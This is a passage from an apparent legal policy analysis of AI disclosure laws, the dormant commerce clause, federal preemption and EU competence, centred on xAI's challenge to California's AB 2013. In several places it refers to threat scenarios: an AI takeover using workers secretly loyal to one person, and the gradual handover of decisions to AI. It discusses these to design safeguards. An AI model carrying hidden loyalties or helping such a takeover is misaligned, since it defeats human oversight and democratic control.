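AB 2013, California's training data law, is the first AI disclosure law in this line of cases to reach a federal appeals court. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2024. According to Popular AI, it covers anyone who builds a generative AI system for public use or substantially modifies one, including free systems and those released since January 1, 2022. It has no size threshold, though it exempts some security, aviation and military systems. The law sets no penalty, so California would probably enforce it through its Unfair Competition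 Law, which it is also using against OpenAI.

Most of the twelve topics that a developer's summary must address are matters of record, such as the sources and approximate size of the datasets, whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information, whether the developer bought or licensed them, when it collected them, and whether it used synthetic data. Two others require the developer to explain how the datasets further the system's intended purpose and why it cleaned or modified the data.

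Besides its vagueness claim, xAI argued that the law compelled speech and took its trade secrets without compensation. Judge Bernal refused the injunction. He first held that the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between models. xAI had argued that California's real aim was to change how the company's chatbot answers, and quoted a passage about data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases". Bernal traced the phrase to a labour federation that supported the bill, and found nothing in the statute meant to influence a model's answers.

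He then chose between the two tests for commercial speech. The Volokh Conspiracy quotes him saying that he might be inclined to find the summaries factual and uncontroversial, which would satisfy *Zauderer*. But the Supreme Court has rarely used that test outside misleading advertising, so he applied *Central Hudson*. He accepted that some consumers could use the summaries, but said later evidence might show that they are of little use or that the duty is broader than necessary. He wrote that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning but had not shown that it was likely to.

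On appeal, xAI asks the court to apply strict scrutiny. It argues that commercial speech means speech that does no more than propose a transaction, and that the company has no economic motive to publish the summaries. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit, filed a brief with 28 scholars and civil society groups in support of California. The nonprofit replies that drug makers have no economic motive to disclose dangerous interactions either, and that this is why disclosure laws exist. It also points out that xAI's lawyers compared training data to ingredients when they argued the trade secrets claim in February.

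The parties also disagree about how to read *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), in which the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that requires drug companies to report on their prices. The court treated the reports as commercial speech and held that the requirement survived intermediate scrutiny, so it didn't need to decide whether *Zauderer* applied. xAI says reporting to a government agency is different from publishing on one's own website. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology answers that Oregon also publishes the reports, except for trade secrets.

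xAI's better argument concerns the state's reason for wanting the information. MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026) summarises its claim that the only interest California asserted before Bernal was "consumer curiosity", which he agreed is generally not enough. In 1996 the federal appeals court in New York blocked a Vermont law on that ground. The law had required labels on milk from cows treated with a growth hormone, and Vermont had defended it mainly by saying that consumers wanted to know. California now says that the summaries help people compare systems and work out where a model's biases or limitations come from. Its allies add child safety and privacy, since some training datasets have contained images of child abuse.

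Judge Forrest pointed to the same weakness at the November 18 hearing by asking where the state's power to demand information ends. *Sanchez*, published nine days earlier, gives California part of an answer because it allows a state to make a company disclose facts about its own operations that bear on a commercial decision. A three-judge panel must ordinarily follow *Sanchez*, though the panel in xAI's case had not ruled by late November.

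### From training data to structural harm

If a legislature required frontier developers to publish an annual assessment of their "risks to democracy", each developer would have to decide what democracy requires, predict how millions of people would use its model, and say how much its product was to blame. *Sanchez* weighs against compelling the predictions, and *X Corp.* weighs against compelling the political judgments. The requirement would very likely face strict scrutiny, and in the Ninth Circuit it would very likely fail.

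Other circuits have ruled similarly on disclosures that assign moral blame. After Congress decided to discourage trade in minerals that funded war in the Congo, regulators required companies to say publicly when their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. struck down that requirement in 2014, and again on rehearing in 2015, objecting that it made companies confess to having blood on their hands. The harm was also structural in this case, and the government lost because of the wording it required. Companies still had to investigate their supply chains and report to regulators.

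A duty to report quantities would be more likely to survive a legal challenge. A developer knows how many operations it used to train a model and what share of its revenue comes from its five largest customers. A regulator that received revenue figures from every developer could calculate a market concentration index without asking any of them to judge its own power.

| Duty | Closest precedent | Likely outcome in the Ninth Circuit |
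|---|---|---|
| A developer assesses its "risks to democracy" | Climate-risk and child-risk reports | Strict scrutiny; probably fails |
| A developer estimates how many jobs its customers have cut | Emissions by suppliers and customers | Strict scrutiny; probably fails |
| A developer states its training compute and its largest customers' share of revenue | A company's own emissions | Intermediate scrutiny; probably survives |
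| A bank states how many loan applications it decided without human review | A company's own emissions | Intermediate scrutiny; probably survives |
| A newspaper states how many of its articles AI wrote | Maryland's political advertising law | Strict or nearly so; probably fails |

The second and fourth rows differ only in who has to report, which matters a great deal for Case B, the ten years of lawful handovers to AI. The duty should fall on the companies that hand over the decisions, even though it would be easier to find a handful of AI developers and make them report on automation across the economy. A developer with 10,000 business customers doesn't know which of them have stopped reviewing decisions, and what those customers do is "diffuse third-party conduct" under *Sanchez*. Requiring the customers to report means more paperwork for more firms, and a size threshold to limit that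 paperwork would leave some of the handovers unmeasured.

Companies can satisfy a rule requiring them to disclose how many decisions people reviewed even if the reviewers approve decisions with little scrutiny. Rules requiring official sign-off have the same weakness. If a bank reports that people reviewed 38,000 of its 40,000 loan decisions, readers can't tell how careful the reviews were. Requiring the bank to report the median review time as well would fix most of that problem, and its own software could supply the figure.

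The last row covers the cultural part of Case B. Maryland required websites, including newspapers' sites, to publish details about their political advertisers. In *Washington Post v. McManus* (2019), the Fourth Circuit blocked the law as applied to the newspapers that sued. Requiring a count of AI-written articles would intrude further, because the count concerns the news itself. Unless courts treat such a count as ordinary product information, a legislature would have to rely on voluntary reporting or its own surveys.

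Even a law that only requires companies to report numbers needs a good justification. California could show that emissions reports reduced emissions, but a drafter would struggle to find a comparable study showing that reports on automated decisions preserve human influence. It is safer to claim an interest that courts already accept, such as helping borrowers decide where to apply or protecting competition. Legislatures should also support their findings with evidence. In *Sanchez*, the court did not accept California's claim that it was preventing misleading speech, because the record did not show that companies that discussed climate change routinely misled anyone.

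### Agency reports, audits and company promises

A legislature can avoid some of these problems by requiring companies to report to an agency instead of the public. According to Part of the Appeal's *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, *Stolfi* means that the Ninth Circuit applies strict scrutiny to requirements to report to the government only if they compel a political or ideological statement. Keeping the reports confidential would also weaken a claim like xAI's that competitors could learn its trade secrets. But confidentiality doesn't exempt a requirement to state opinions from strict scrutiny, which the court applied in *NetChoice* even though the child-risk reports were confidential.

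Agencies have collected facts about market power from companies for over a century. The Federal Trade Commission Act lets the FTC order companies to file special reports, and in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950) the Supreme Court accepted that it may do so merely to check that nobody is breaking the law. In January 2024 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to describe their investments and partnerships with one another. A year later its staff published a report on how such deals could affect access to computing power and make it harder for AI developers to switch cloud providers. The report comes close to a public assessment of structural risk, and the opinions in it were the government's rather than the companies'.

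Courts keep pointing legislatures towards that division of labour. The *NIFLA* majority told California it could run its own information campaign, and the *Sanchez* majority mentioned state estimates. A statute could require each bank, insurer and hospital to report its number of unreviewed decisions, and require a public agency to add up the numbers and write the assessment of what they mean. That would give Case B an official measure of how far the drift has gone, which it otherwise lacks.

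Confidential reports work less well for Case A, the takeover with loyal AI workers, because the agency that receives them may answer to the governor. A supplier could report which public bodies use its systems and who has authority to change the systems' instructions, but the report should go to the legislature or an independent auditor. A developer that had built in a secret loyalty would not report it. The duty to report would still help, because a prosecutor could charge the developer with filing a false report without proving an attempted coup.

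Federal law has also required outside audits of the accounts of companies that sell shares to the public since the 1930s. Accountants check figures against published standards, and the Illinois audits of frontier developers similarly compare a company's conduct with its legal duties and its own framework. An auditor of "effects on democracy" would have no agreed standard to apply. A law requiring such audits would also compel an opinion from an auditor the company has to pay instead of from the company itself, and a judge might see little difference. No court has issued a controlling decision on compulsory AI audits.

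A third approach relies on what a company has already promised. The *X Corp.* judges' remark about existing policies suggests that a state may require companies to publish the rules they already follow. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a federal securities law, is a useful model. It requires public companies to disclose whether they have a code of ethics for senior financial officers and, if not, why not. A legislature could likewise ask developers whether they have a policy against training models to be secretly loyal to an individual, and require them to publish any such policy. A developer could truthfully answer no, but if it answered yes and broke the policy, the state could treat the statement as deceptive. However, companies would learn to promise little, particularly if vague promises carried less legal risk than precise ones.

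### Whether AI transparency laws are in danger

Supporters of these laws have reason to be confident. AB 2013 has survived its first test, and *Stolfi* and *Sanchez* show that duties to disclose facts can pass intermediate scrutiny, so California could win even if the Ninth Circuit refuses to apply *Zauderer*. Several other federal appeals courts have applied *Zauderer* to laws unrelated to deceptive advertising, including rules on mercury labels and the origin of meat. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court cited *Zauderer* when it told lower courts how to review the disclosure rules for social media platforms. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* quotes a spokesperson for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports California, as saying that xAI's chance of winning is "probably pretty low".

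The same article explains that supporters are still worried because a broad First Amendment ruling for xAI could undermine California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 at once. xAI also wants the Supreme Court's lenient test confined to misleading advertising, which LawAI warns would threaten disclosure rules in finance and other fields.

The Supreme Court may take up the question in the Oregon drug case, now called *PhRMA v. O'Day*. On June 22, 2026, it asked the federal government whether it should hear the drug companies' appeal. *Justices' "CVSG" Signals Interest in Drug Companies' Challenge* (Morgan, 2026) notes that the Court issues only about a dozen such invitations a term, out of thousands of petitions. Morgan works for the Washington Legal Foundation, which opposes the Oregon law, but the invitation is still a sign of interest. xAI has also filed a brief in the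 case, arguing that if Oregon wins, governments could make any company disclose anything they think might interest consumers.

SB 53 is probably more vulnerable to challenge than AB 2013. A developer's summary of its catastrophic risk assessments contains predictions, and a challenger would compare the duty to publish it to the climate-risk reporting requirement that failed in *Sanchez*. California could answer that the developer is describing tests it ran on its own product, that it chooses its own methods, and that nobody seriously disputes that mass death is bad. Those are good arguments, but they would be weaker if SB 53 covered structural harm, because people disagree about what counts as structural harm. Adding a structural risk assessment to a frontier AI law could therefore put the law's existing duties at risk if a court decides that they can't be separated from the new one.

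The *Sanchez* court sent back to the trial judge the question of whether SB 253's rule on other companies' emissions can be separated from the rest of the law. If it can't, a ruling against that rule could also strike down the duty to report a company's own emissions. A drafter can reduce this risk by putting each structural disclosure in its own section, with its own findings, and by stating that the rest of the law should remain in force if that section is struck down. Putting the disclosure in a separate statute would be safer.

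## What a US state may do: interstate commerce and federal supremacy

The First Amendment and the vagueness doctrine limit both Congress and the states, but a court may also strike down a state law for interfering with trade between states, and Congress may override it. Both risks are greater for laws against structural and diffuse harms, because these harms spread across the whole country while a state can mostly act only inside its borders.

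### Three strands of the dormant commerce clause

The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce "among the several States". It doesn't expressly forbid states to regulate that commerce, but since the nineteenth century the Supreme Court has inferred a limit on their power to do so, called the dormant commerce clause. Courts apply it in three ways.

Courts strike down state laws that protect local businesses from out-of-state competitors. New Jersey, for example, could not close its landfills to other states' rubbish while keeping them open to its own. Courts have also struck down some laws that control business done in other states. In *Baldwin v. G.A.F. Seelig* (1935), the Supreme Court stopped New York from excluding milk that a dealer had bought in Vermont for less than New York's minimum price.

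Finally, courts sometimes weigh a law's burden on interstate trade against its local benefits, using a test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Arizona wanted credit for its good cantaloupes, so it ordered a grower to pack them in Arizona instead of trucking them 31 miles to a plant in California. The grower would have had to build a second plant for about $200,000. The Court ruled for the grower, explaining that a law that treats local and out-of-state businesses alike stands unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" in relation to its local benefits.

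### How nine justices split over pork

In 2018, about 63% of California's voters approved a ban on selling pork from breeding pigs kept in stalls too small to turn around in, or from their offspring. California imports almost all its pork, so farmers elsewhere would pay most of the cost at first. Two farm groups sued and lost in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). How much of the *Pike* test survives depends on how the justices divided in that case.

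In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, the farmers conceded that the law put the same burdens on producers inside and outside California, so the justices did not divide over discrimination (Barnett and Blackman 2023, an edited version of the opinions). The farmers asked instead for a nearly automatic rule against state laws that have the "practical effect" of controlling commerce elsewhere. All nine justices refused. Justice Gorsuch, writing for five, read *Baldwin* and two later cases about alcohol prices as ordinary cases of protectionism, and the four dissenters agreed that the rule the farmers wanted did not exist.

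That left the *Pike* claim, which raised the questions of whether judges can weigh a law's economic costs against its moral and health benefits and whether the farmers had described a heavy enough burden.

| Justices | Can judges do this weighing? | Was the alleged burden heavy enough? | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | For California |
| Barrett | No | Yes | For California |
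| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes | No | For California |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | To let the suit continue |

Six justices kept the *Pike* test and five thought the burden was heavy enough, but only four held both views, so the farmers lost 5–4. Gorsuch wrote that judges have no neutral legal rule for comparing costs to some people with moral benefits to others. Chief Justice Roberts would have counted costs across the whole market, including an alleged rise of more than $13 per pig and effects on farmers who never meant to sell in California.

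Lower courts now have to work out which opinion to follow. When no single rationale has a majority, they usually follow the narrowest one that supports the result. In *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*, a panel published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the appellate lawyer Paul Mezzina said there is an argument for treating the four-justice view of the burden as controlling, even though five justices disagreed with it. Under that view, a company has little basis for a challenge if it can change its production, make a separate version for the state or stop selling there. Arnold & Porter's *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a law firm's memo for the industry group American Innovators Network, attributes this view to the Court, but only four justices signed that part of the opinion. A challenger to a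 state AI law therefore has better odds than the memo implies, especially if the case reaches the Supreme Court.

### Applying the three strands to a frontier AI law

Suppose a state copies SB 53's triggers, which depend on the computing power used to train a model and on the developer's revenue.

A discrimination claim would probably fail. The triggers don't mention location, and in California they cover many local companies. In a state with no frontier developer, every regulated company would come from elsewhere, but that alone isn't discrimination. In *Exxon v. Governor of Maryland* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on oil refiners running petrol stations in Maryland, although Maryland had no refiners. A law could still face a successful challenge if legislators set the revenue figure to spare a local company. In 2010 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that gave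 better sales rights to wineries making up to 30,000 gallons a year, a limit that included every winery in Massachusetts.

Control of out-of-state conduct is a more serious objection. A developer may train a model in Texas, count worldwide revenue towards the threshold, and have only a small office in the state that regulates it. *Ross* did not settle whether a state can regulate such a company's work directly. California's pork law banned the sale of certain pork within the state. Mezzina thought that banning Iowa farmers from raising pigs cruelly if the meat later reached California would still raise serious questions, because it would regulate farming in Iowa. By the same reasoning, "no one may offer such a model in this state without publishing a safety framework" is legally much safer than "no one may train such a model without publishing one".

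The a16z panel's moderator pointed out that SB 53 has no provision limiting it to development or deployment in California. William Jay, a panellist, objected to laws that forbid a company to market a model until it has filed documents with one state, because the company then needs that state's permission to do business everywhere. But Allon Kedem, another panellist, noted that courts may read a law with no stated geographic limit as covering only in-state sales and use. California's Supreme Court already presumes that the legislature doesn't mean to regulate events outside the state. Illinois's ban on operating without a current disclosure statement depends less on such a reading, because it covers only activity in Illinois.

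Duties on a company's internal use of its own models are the weakest in this respect. California can defend them fairly easily against a developer based in San Francisco. Illinois would have a harder time if a Texas company used an unreleased model only in Texas. With no sale in Illinois to point to, the state would have to argue that an accident or attack could harm people in Illinois. Arnold & Porter accept that significant in-state effects may be enough, and that states are on "relatively firm ground" when they regulate AI that companies develop, deploy or sell in the state. The clearest loss for a state since *Ross* came in 2025, when the Eighth Circuit stopped Minnesota from regulating the prices drug makers charged wholesalers in sales outside Minnesota.

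Under *Pike*, a challenger must show more than compliance costs. Arnold & Porter think the best targets are laws that a company can't avoid by leaving the state, that prevent it from making a separate version, or whose costs it can't pass on or fall mostly on customers elsewhere. A duty to publish a safety framework has few of these features, because the company can serve the same model everywhere and publish one document. A duty to train a model differently has more of them, since training a second model for one state could be very expensive. The company could still block access from that state (geofencing). That works for a chatbot but not for a model whose weights anyone can download, so developers of open-weight models would have the best *Pike* claim. Even they might fail, because the Supreme Court doesn't protect a particular way of doing business, and a court could see giving the model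 away as one.

Leaving a state might not be realistic for a company if the state's market is big enough. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reports lawmakers' estimate that California, New York and Illinois have about 20% of the country's population and 40% of its AI market. On those figures, their market per resident is more than two and a half times as large as in the rest of the country. Dougherty doesn't say whether "market" is measured by where customers live or where AI companies are based. The difference matters because a company can lose customers by leaving a state, but it can't escape a law on sales by moving its headquarters.

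Challengers would use the 40% to argue that nobody can really choose to leave. They would also quote lawmakers' claim that the three laws create a de facto national standard as evidence that the states mean to govern everyone. The states could reasonably reply that similar laws make compliance cheaper, since one set of documents can serve all three, and that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill. In *Ross*, some out-of-state farmers' support for the pork law helped California show that it had disfavoured a method of production and not outsiders.

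### Cato's obstruction doctrine

*Ross* made state AI laws harder to challenge, and some opponents want to argue on different grounds. In *The Obstruction Doctrine*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, Frazier (2026) proposes that courts strike down state laws that close off a national market, fragment a subject that needs one national rule, or hinder an established federal project. He bases the idea on *Buck v. Kuykendall* (1925). Buck wanted to run buses between Seattle and Portland on a road that the federal government had helped pay for. Washington state refused to let him because it thought the route already had enough service, and the Supreme Court ruled for Buck.

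Frazier describes the doctrine as a new synthesis and says that whether it combines the right cases is open to debate. He also responds to the objection that *Buck* is a dormant commerce clause case and that *Ross* weakened that doctrine. He argues that the justices in *Ross* doubted only whether judges can weigh moral aims against economic costs, and did not question the older principles of market access and uniformity.

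The market-access part adds little to the case against frontier AI laws, which let any developer compete. His argument for uniformity is stronger. In *Southern Pacific v. Arizona* (1945), the Court struck down a limit of 14 passenger cars or 70 freight cars per train because railways would have had to break up and reassemble trains at the state border. A model that serves every state at once is in a somewhat similar position. But the *Ross* majority distinguished the transport cases, noting that pigs "are not trucks or trains", and a duty to publish documents doesn't prevent a model from operating across state lines. Three justices added that an industry that needs one national rule can ask Congress for it. The argument that states must yield to a federal project is weakest where Congress has passed no law on the subject, because a judge would have to guess the federal policy.

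### National benefits, local law

Frazier quotes a sponsor of New York's law, who said it was needed to keep everyone in the "city, state, country, and world" safe. That justification is awkward under *Pike*, which counts local benefits. For catastrophic risk, New York can still answer that a biological attack could kill New Yorkers. It is harder to show a local benefit from preventing structural harm.

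In Case B, the ten years of lawful handovers to AI, Illinois might make developers redesign their models so that fewer businesses across the country handed over decisions. Illinois has less than 4% of the US population, so if the benefit were spread evenly, more than 96% of it would go to people elsewhere, while developers and customers in other states paid most of the cost. In *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), the Supreme Court considered another Illinois law, which let a state official block takeover bids for companies even when most of the shareholders lived elsewhere. A majority held that protecting non-resident shareholders could not count in the law's favour, because Illinois had no legitimate interest in protecting them.

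Climate law offers some support for state laws aimed at harms that fall mostly elsewhere. California scores transport fuels by the greenhouse gases released in making and burning them, wherever that happens, even though most of the benefit of cutting emissions goes to the rest of the world. In *Rocky Mountain Farmers Union v. Corey* (2013), the Ninth Circuit rejected the claim that this unlawfully controlled conduct in other states, because the rule applied to fuel sold in California. The farmers in *Ross* conceded that a state may sometimes ban goods that its people consider immoral, regardless of where companies make them.

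A drafter should therefore describe the benefit in terms of what happens to residents. "A patient in Illinois can have a human doctor reconsider an insurer's refusal" is a local benefit, even if the same rule would also be good for Ohio, while "humanity keeps its influence over the economy" is mostly a national or global one. The narrower wording makes the law easier to defend, but it leaves out most of Case B, because the wages, votes and markets there are national. For AI laws, it is an open question whether a state may count its own small share of a national benefit against costs imposed elsewhere.

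### Where a state has the most freedom

A state faces few of these problems when it acts as a customer. In *Reeves v. Stake* (1980), the Supreme Court let South Dakota sell cement from its own plant to its residents first during a shortage, because the dormant commerce clause limits states when they regulate, not when they trade. A state could choose to buy AI systems only from suppliers that keep tamper-proof logs and refuse concealed instructions. But it may not use its purchases to police a supplier's other business. Wisconsin once refused to buy from companies that had repeatedly broken federal labour law, and in 1986 the Court held that this was in effect regulation, which federal labour law displaced.

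Rules for the state's own agencies are safer still, and they are the ones that matter most for Case A, the takeover with loyal AI workers. A statute requiring a named human officer to sign each arrest order regulates the state's police and hardly affects trade. Congress would also struggle to override it. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that forbade states to authorise sports betting, because Congress may regulate people and companies but may not give orders to state legislatures. A federal law requiring a state to let software sign its arrest orders would be a similar kind of order.

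Employment inside the state is another traditional state subject. Maine required companies that closed a large plant to pay the workers severance, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in *Fort Halifax Packing v. Coyne* (1987) against claims that federal pension and labour law displaced it. A state could require similar payments when an employer replaces workers with AI, so the lack of such a rule is a policy choice. In Case B, the payments would partly make up for lost wages but would not restore the bargaining power workers have when employers need them. New York has taken a smaller step. Since 2025, the form employers must file to announce mass layoffs has included a question about whether automation was a cause, which gives the state some evidence if employers answer honestly.

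State antitrust law can also go further than federal law. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that states may let customers who indirectly overpaid a cartel recover damages, which federal law mostly doesn't allow. A year later, in *California v. American Stores*, it held that a state may ask a court to undo a merger under the federal Clayton Act, even though the FTC had already settled its objections to the merger. *Exxon* goes further, because it let Maryland keep refiners out of a whole line of business in the state without accusing any of them of wrongdoing. A state could probably bar frontier developers from owning, say, hospitals or banks there. If it tried to break up a developer's national business, it would again face the limits in *Edgar*.

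A few states have an additional power because they charter the companies. In *CTS v. Dynamics* (1987), the Court upheld an Indiana takeover law that, unlike the one in *Edgar*, covered only companies incorporated in Indiana. In October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and of California let the company restructure after it accepted conditions on safety and governance. A legislature could write such conditions into its corporate law, for example by giving independent directors control over who may change a model's hidden instructions. But companies can reincorporate in another state, as Tesla did when it left Delaware for Texas in 2024.

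### Why a state must leave federal agencies alone

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out lawful activity of the federal government. This seems a large gap if Case A happens in Washington, but a state mostly can't close it. Under the doctrine of intergovernmental immunity, a state may not regulate the federal government directly or discriminate against it or the companies it works with. In *Johnson v. Maryland* (1920), the Supreme Court overturned Maryland's conviction of a post office driver who had no state driving licence. By the same reasoning, California can't decide whether the Pentagon may replace officers with AI agents.

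States have more room to regulate companies that sell to federal agencies than to regulate the agencies themselves. In *North Dakota v. United States* (1990), the Court allowed the state to require labels on alcohol that suppliers shipped to military bases there. A neutral rule requiring developers to report all their government customers might survive on that reasoning, though secrecy rules would get in the way. But in *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Court unanimously struck down a workers' compensation law that singled out people working for the federal government at one nuclear site. A state rule that made developers refuse federal orders would very likely conflict with federal procurement law. California's drafters might have been able to write a slightly narrower exclusion, but omitting it would not have let the state regulate federal agencies.

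A state law largely has to exclude federal activity, but a federal law does not, because Congress can regulate federal agencies. The leading House bill on frontier AI nevertheless has the same exclusion, as Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) shows. The bill also repeats most of California's definition, including the harm thresholds and the single-incident requirement.

### An executive order is not a federal law

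On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). One of its objections to state laws is that they "sometimes impermissibly regulate beyond State borders". The order directed the Attorney General to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court, and directed agencies to look for ways to displace those laws or withhold grants from states that have them.

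The order did not cancel any state law. The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties superior to state law, and a president's policy is none of these. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), President George W. Bush had told state courts to follow an international court's judgment about Mexican prisoners, and the Supreme Court held that Texas could ignore him because Congress had not made the judgment binding. Federal agencies can displace state law by regulation, but only if Congress has given them the power to do so. In 2019 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. struck down the Federal Communications Commission's blanket ban on state net neutrality rules because the agency lacked that power.

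The task force therefore has to rely on existing legal arguments, such as the dormant commerce clause, which the Justice Department did not use when it joined xAI's suit against Colorado. Still, a state considering a new law has to plan for a legal fight with the federal government as well as with a developer. The order poses less of a threat where states have the most freedom. Officials drafting a proposal for Congress were instructed not to recommend overriding state laws on child safety or on a state's own purchase and use of AI.

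### Preemption bills in Congress

Congress, unlike the President, can preempt state laws. It can also permit state laws that the dormant commerce clause would otherwise forbid, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Prudential Insurance v. Benjamin* (1946). If the clause leaves a gap in a state's law, Congress can therefore let the state fill it.

So far, federal legislators have mostly tried to restrict the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). According to Trahan's FAQ (2026), the draft would "federalize" SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Obernolte and Trahan introduced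 a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23.

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning transparency, outside audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk. Trahan's summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the Act's targets. The Act would preserve generally applicable laws, rules on how businesses use AI, laws protecting minors, and rules on a state's own purchases and use. It would therefore spare the state measures that would help most with Cases A and B. It is less clear whether a state could require frontier developers to report on structural risks. The state would argue that Congress had displaced only duties about catastrophic risk, and a developer would answer that the required report was in substance the same kind.

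In Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the sponsors say the override would give developers one clear standard instead of a "fifty-state patchwork". The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, that the bill would override state safeguards and give whistleblowers no way to report violations. The three existing laws share nearly all their definitions, which weakens the patchwork argument. It would be stronger if many states wrote their own definitions of structural harm.

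In return, the bill would let state attorneys general who opted in sue developers for penalties. The President can't dismiss them, so they would provide some of the independence that *Trump v. Slaughter* took away from federal regulators. But under the independent assessment section of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a state could not sue a developer while the US Attorney General was already suing it over the same violation, and a later federal suit would pause the state's case. A president who wanted to protect a friendly developer could have the Justice Department sue first and then settle cheaply.

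LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. That month, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would place a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. If the override covered every state law on AI, it could also remove rules on how banks or insurers use AI, which the House bill would leave in place. Neither proposal had become law by early December 2026, and the House bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first. Until Congress acts, the validity of the state frontier laws depends only on the constitutional arguments.

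## What the European Union may do: legal basis and competence

An American state may legislate on almost any subject unless the Constitution or Congress prevents it, but the European Union may legislate only where its member states have given it the power in a treaty. This principle is called conferral, and the member states keep all other powers. Someone drafting an EU law on structural harm therefore has to find a treaty article that authorises it before considering free speech or clear wording. No article mentions AI. Democracy is one of the EU's founding values, but no article gives the EU a general power to pass laws that protect it. The article EU legislators have used most for digital technology is about trade.

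### The power to build a market

Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) lets the EU harmonise national laws to make the internal market work. That market is the area in which goods, services, people and capital move freely between member states. A law under Article 114 needs the support of the European Parliament and, normally, of 15 of the 27 governments, representing 65% of the population. A government that loses the vote can ask the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, to annul the law for lack of a proper legal basis.

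Germany challenged the EU's 1998 ban on nearly all tobacco advertising. In the first *Tobacco Advertising* case (C-376/98), decided in 2000, the Court annulled the whole directive. It held that Article 114, then numbered differently, gives no general power to regulate the market. A law must genuinely aim to improve the market by removing obstacles to trade or appreciable distortions of competition. It isn't enough that national laws differ, or that the differences might in theory hinder trade. The Court accepted that the EU could probably ban tobacco advertisements in magazines, because national bans would stop some magazines from crossing borders. But banning advertisements on posters, parasols and café ashtrays did not help trade in those things. The directive also let member states impose stricter rules, so even a magazine that complied with it had no guarantee of free circulation.

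The treaty forbade the EU to harmonise national laws for the sake of public health, but the Court said in the same judgment that health can be a decisive factor in the content of a law that genuinely serves the market. This left drafters considerable freedom. The EU then passed a narrower ban covering the press, radio, the internet and cross-border sponsorship, which the Court upheld in 2006.

Later cases made it easier to show that a law serves the market. In *Vodafone* (C-58/08), decided in 2010, mobile operators challenged an EU cap on the price of calls made abroad, which had averaged €1.15 a minute. Governments had not yet adopted conflicting caps on retail prices, but the Court accepted that they probably would, and that the EU could act first. It repeated that consumer protection could be a decisive factor in legislators' choices. *The Role of Article 114 TFEU in Balancing Fundamental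 Rights* (Marušić, 2025) cites a 2015 judgment on the EU's ban on selling seal products, in which the Court held that a law's preamble need only indicate the general situation behind it, without naming the countries whose rules caused the problem.

The most useful precedent for structural harm may be a 2009 case about surveillance. An EU directive made telecoms companies store records of their customers' calls and messages so that police could use them. Ireland argued that the directive was really about fighting crime. The Court upheld its legal basis because it regulated what companies had to do, and differing national storage rules would have imposed different costs on them. An Article 114 law can therefore pursue an aim from outside the market, as long as it does so by regulating businesses that operate across borders.

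In Case A, the takeover with loyal AI workers, the EU could therefore more easily regulate what suppliers may sell to governments than who must sign an arrest order in each country. Arrest orders are not traded, so a common rule on signing them would be much like the ban on ashtrays. The companies in Case B, the ten years of lawful handovers to AI, mostly trade across borders, so the EU could regulate many of the individual handovers.

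### How the AI Act fits that power

The AI Act of 2024 has two legal bases. Article 16 TFEU, which lets the EU legislate on personal data, supports a few restrictions on police use of AI, such as recognising faces in public places. Article 114 supports everything else. According to the Act's preamble, some countries had already explored their own rules, and diverging rules could fragment the market. Marušić connects this wording to the Court's acceptance of laws that prevent likely future obstacles. She also sets out the opposite argument, that the Act's real purpose is to protect fundamental rights and the market is incidental. No member state sued within the treaty's two-month limit, so the most likely challenger now is a company that is fined and argues in its defence that the Act is invalid. It would probably lose, because the Act regulates products sold throughout the EU.

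Partly because of its legal basis, the Act works much like EU law on toys or lifts. It places most duties on whoever puts a system on the market, and some on organisations that use it. Systems for listed "high-risk" purposes, such as hiring, credit scoring, deciding on benefits or influencing how people vote, need risk management, logs and a design that allows human oversight. Assessors examine one system at a time. This works for a benefits system that makes mistakes, but in Case B every system may pass its checks while people still lose influence. Marušić reports a related concern that technical procedures may protect rights less well than human rights law does.

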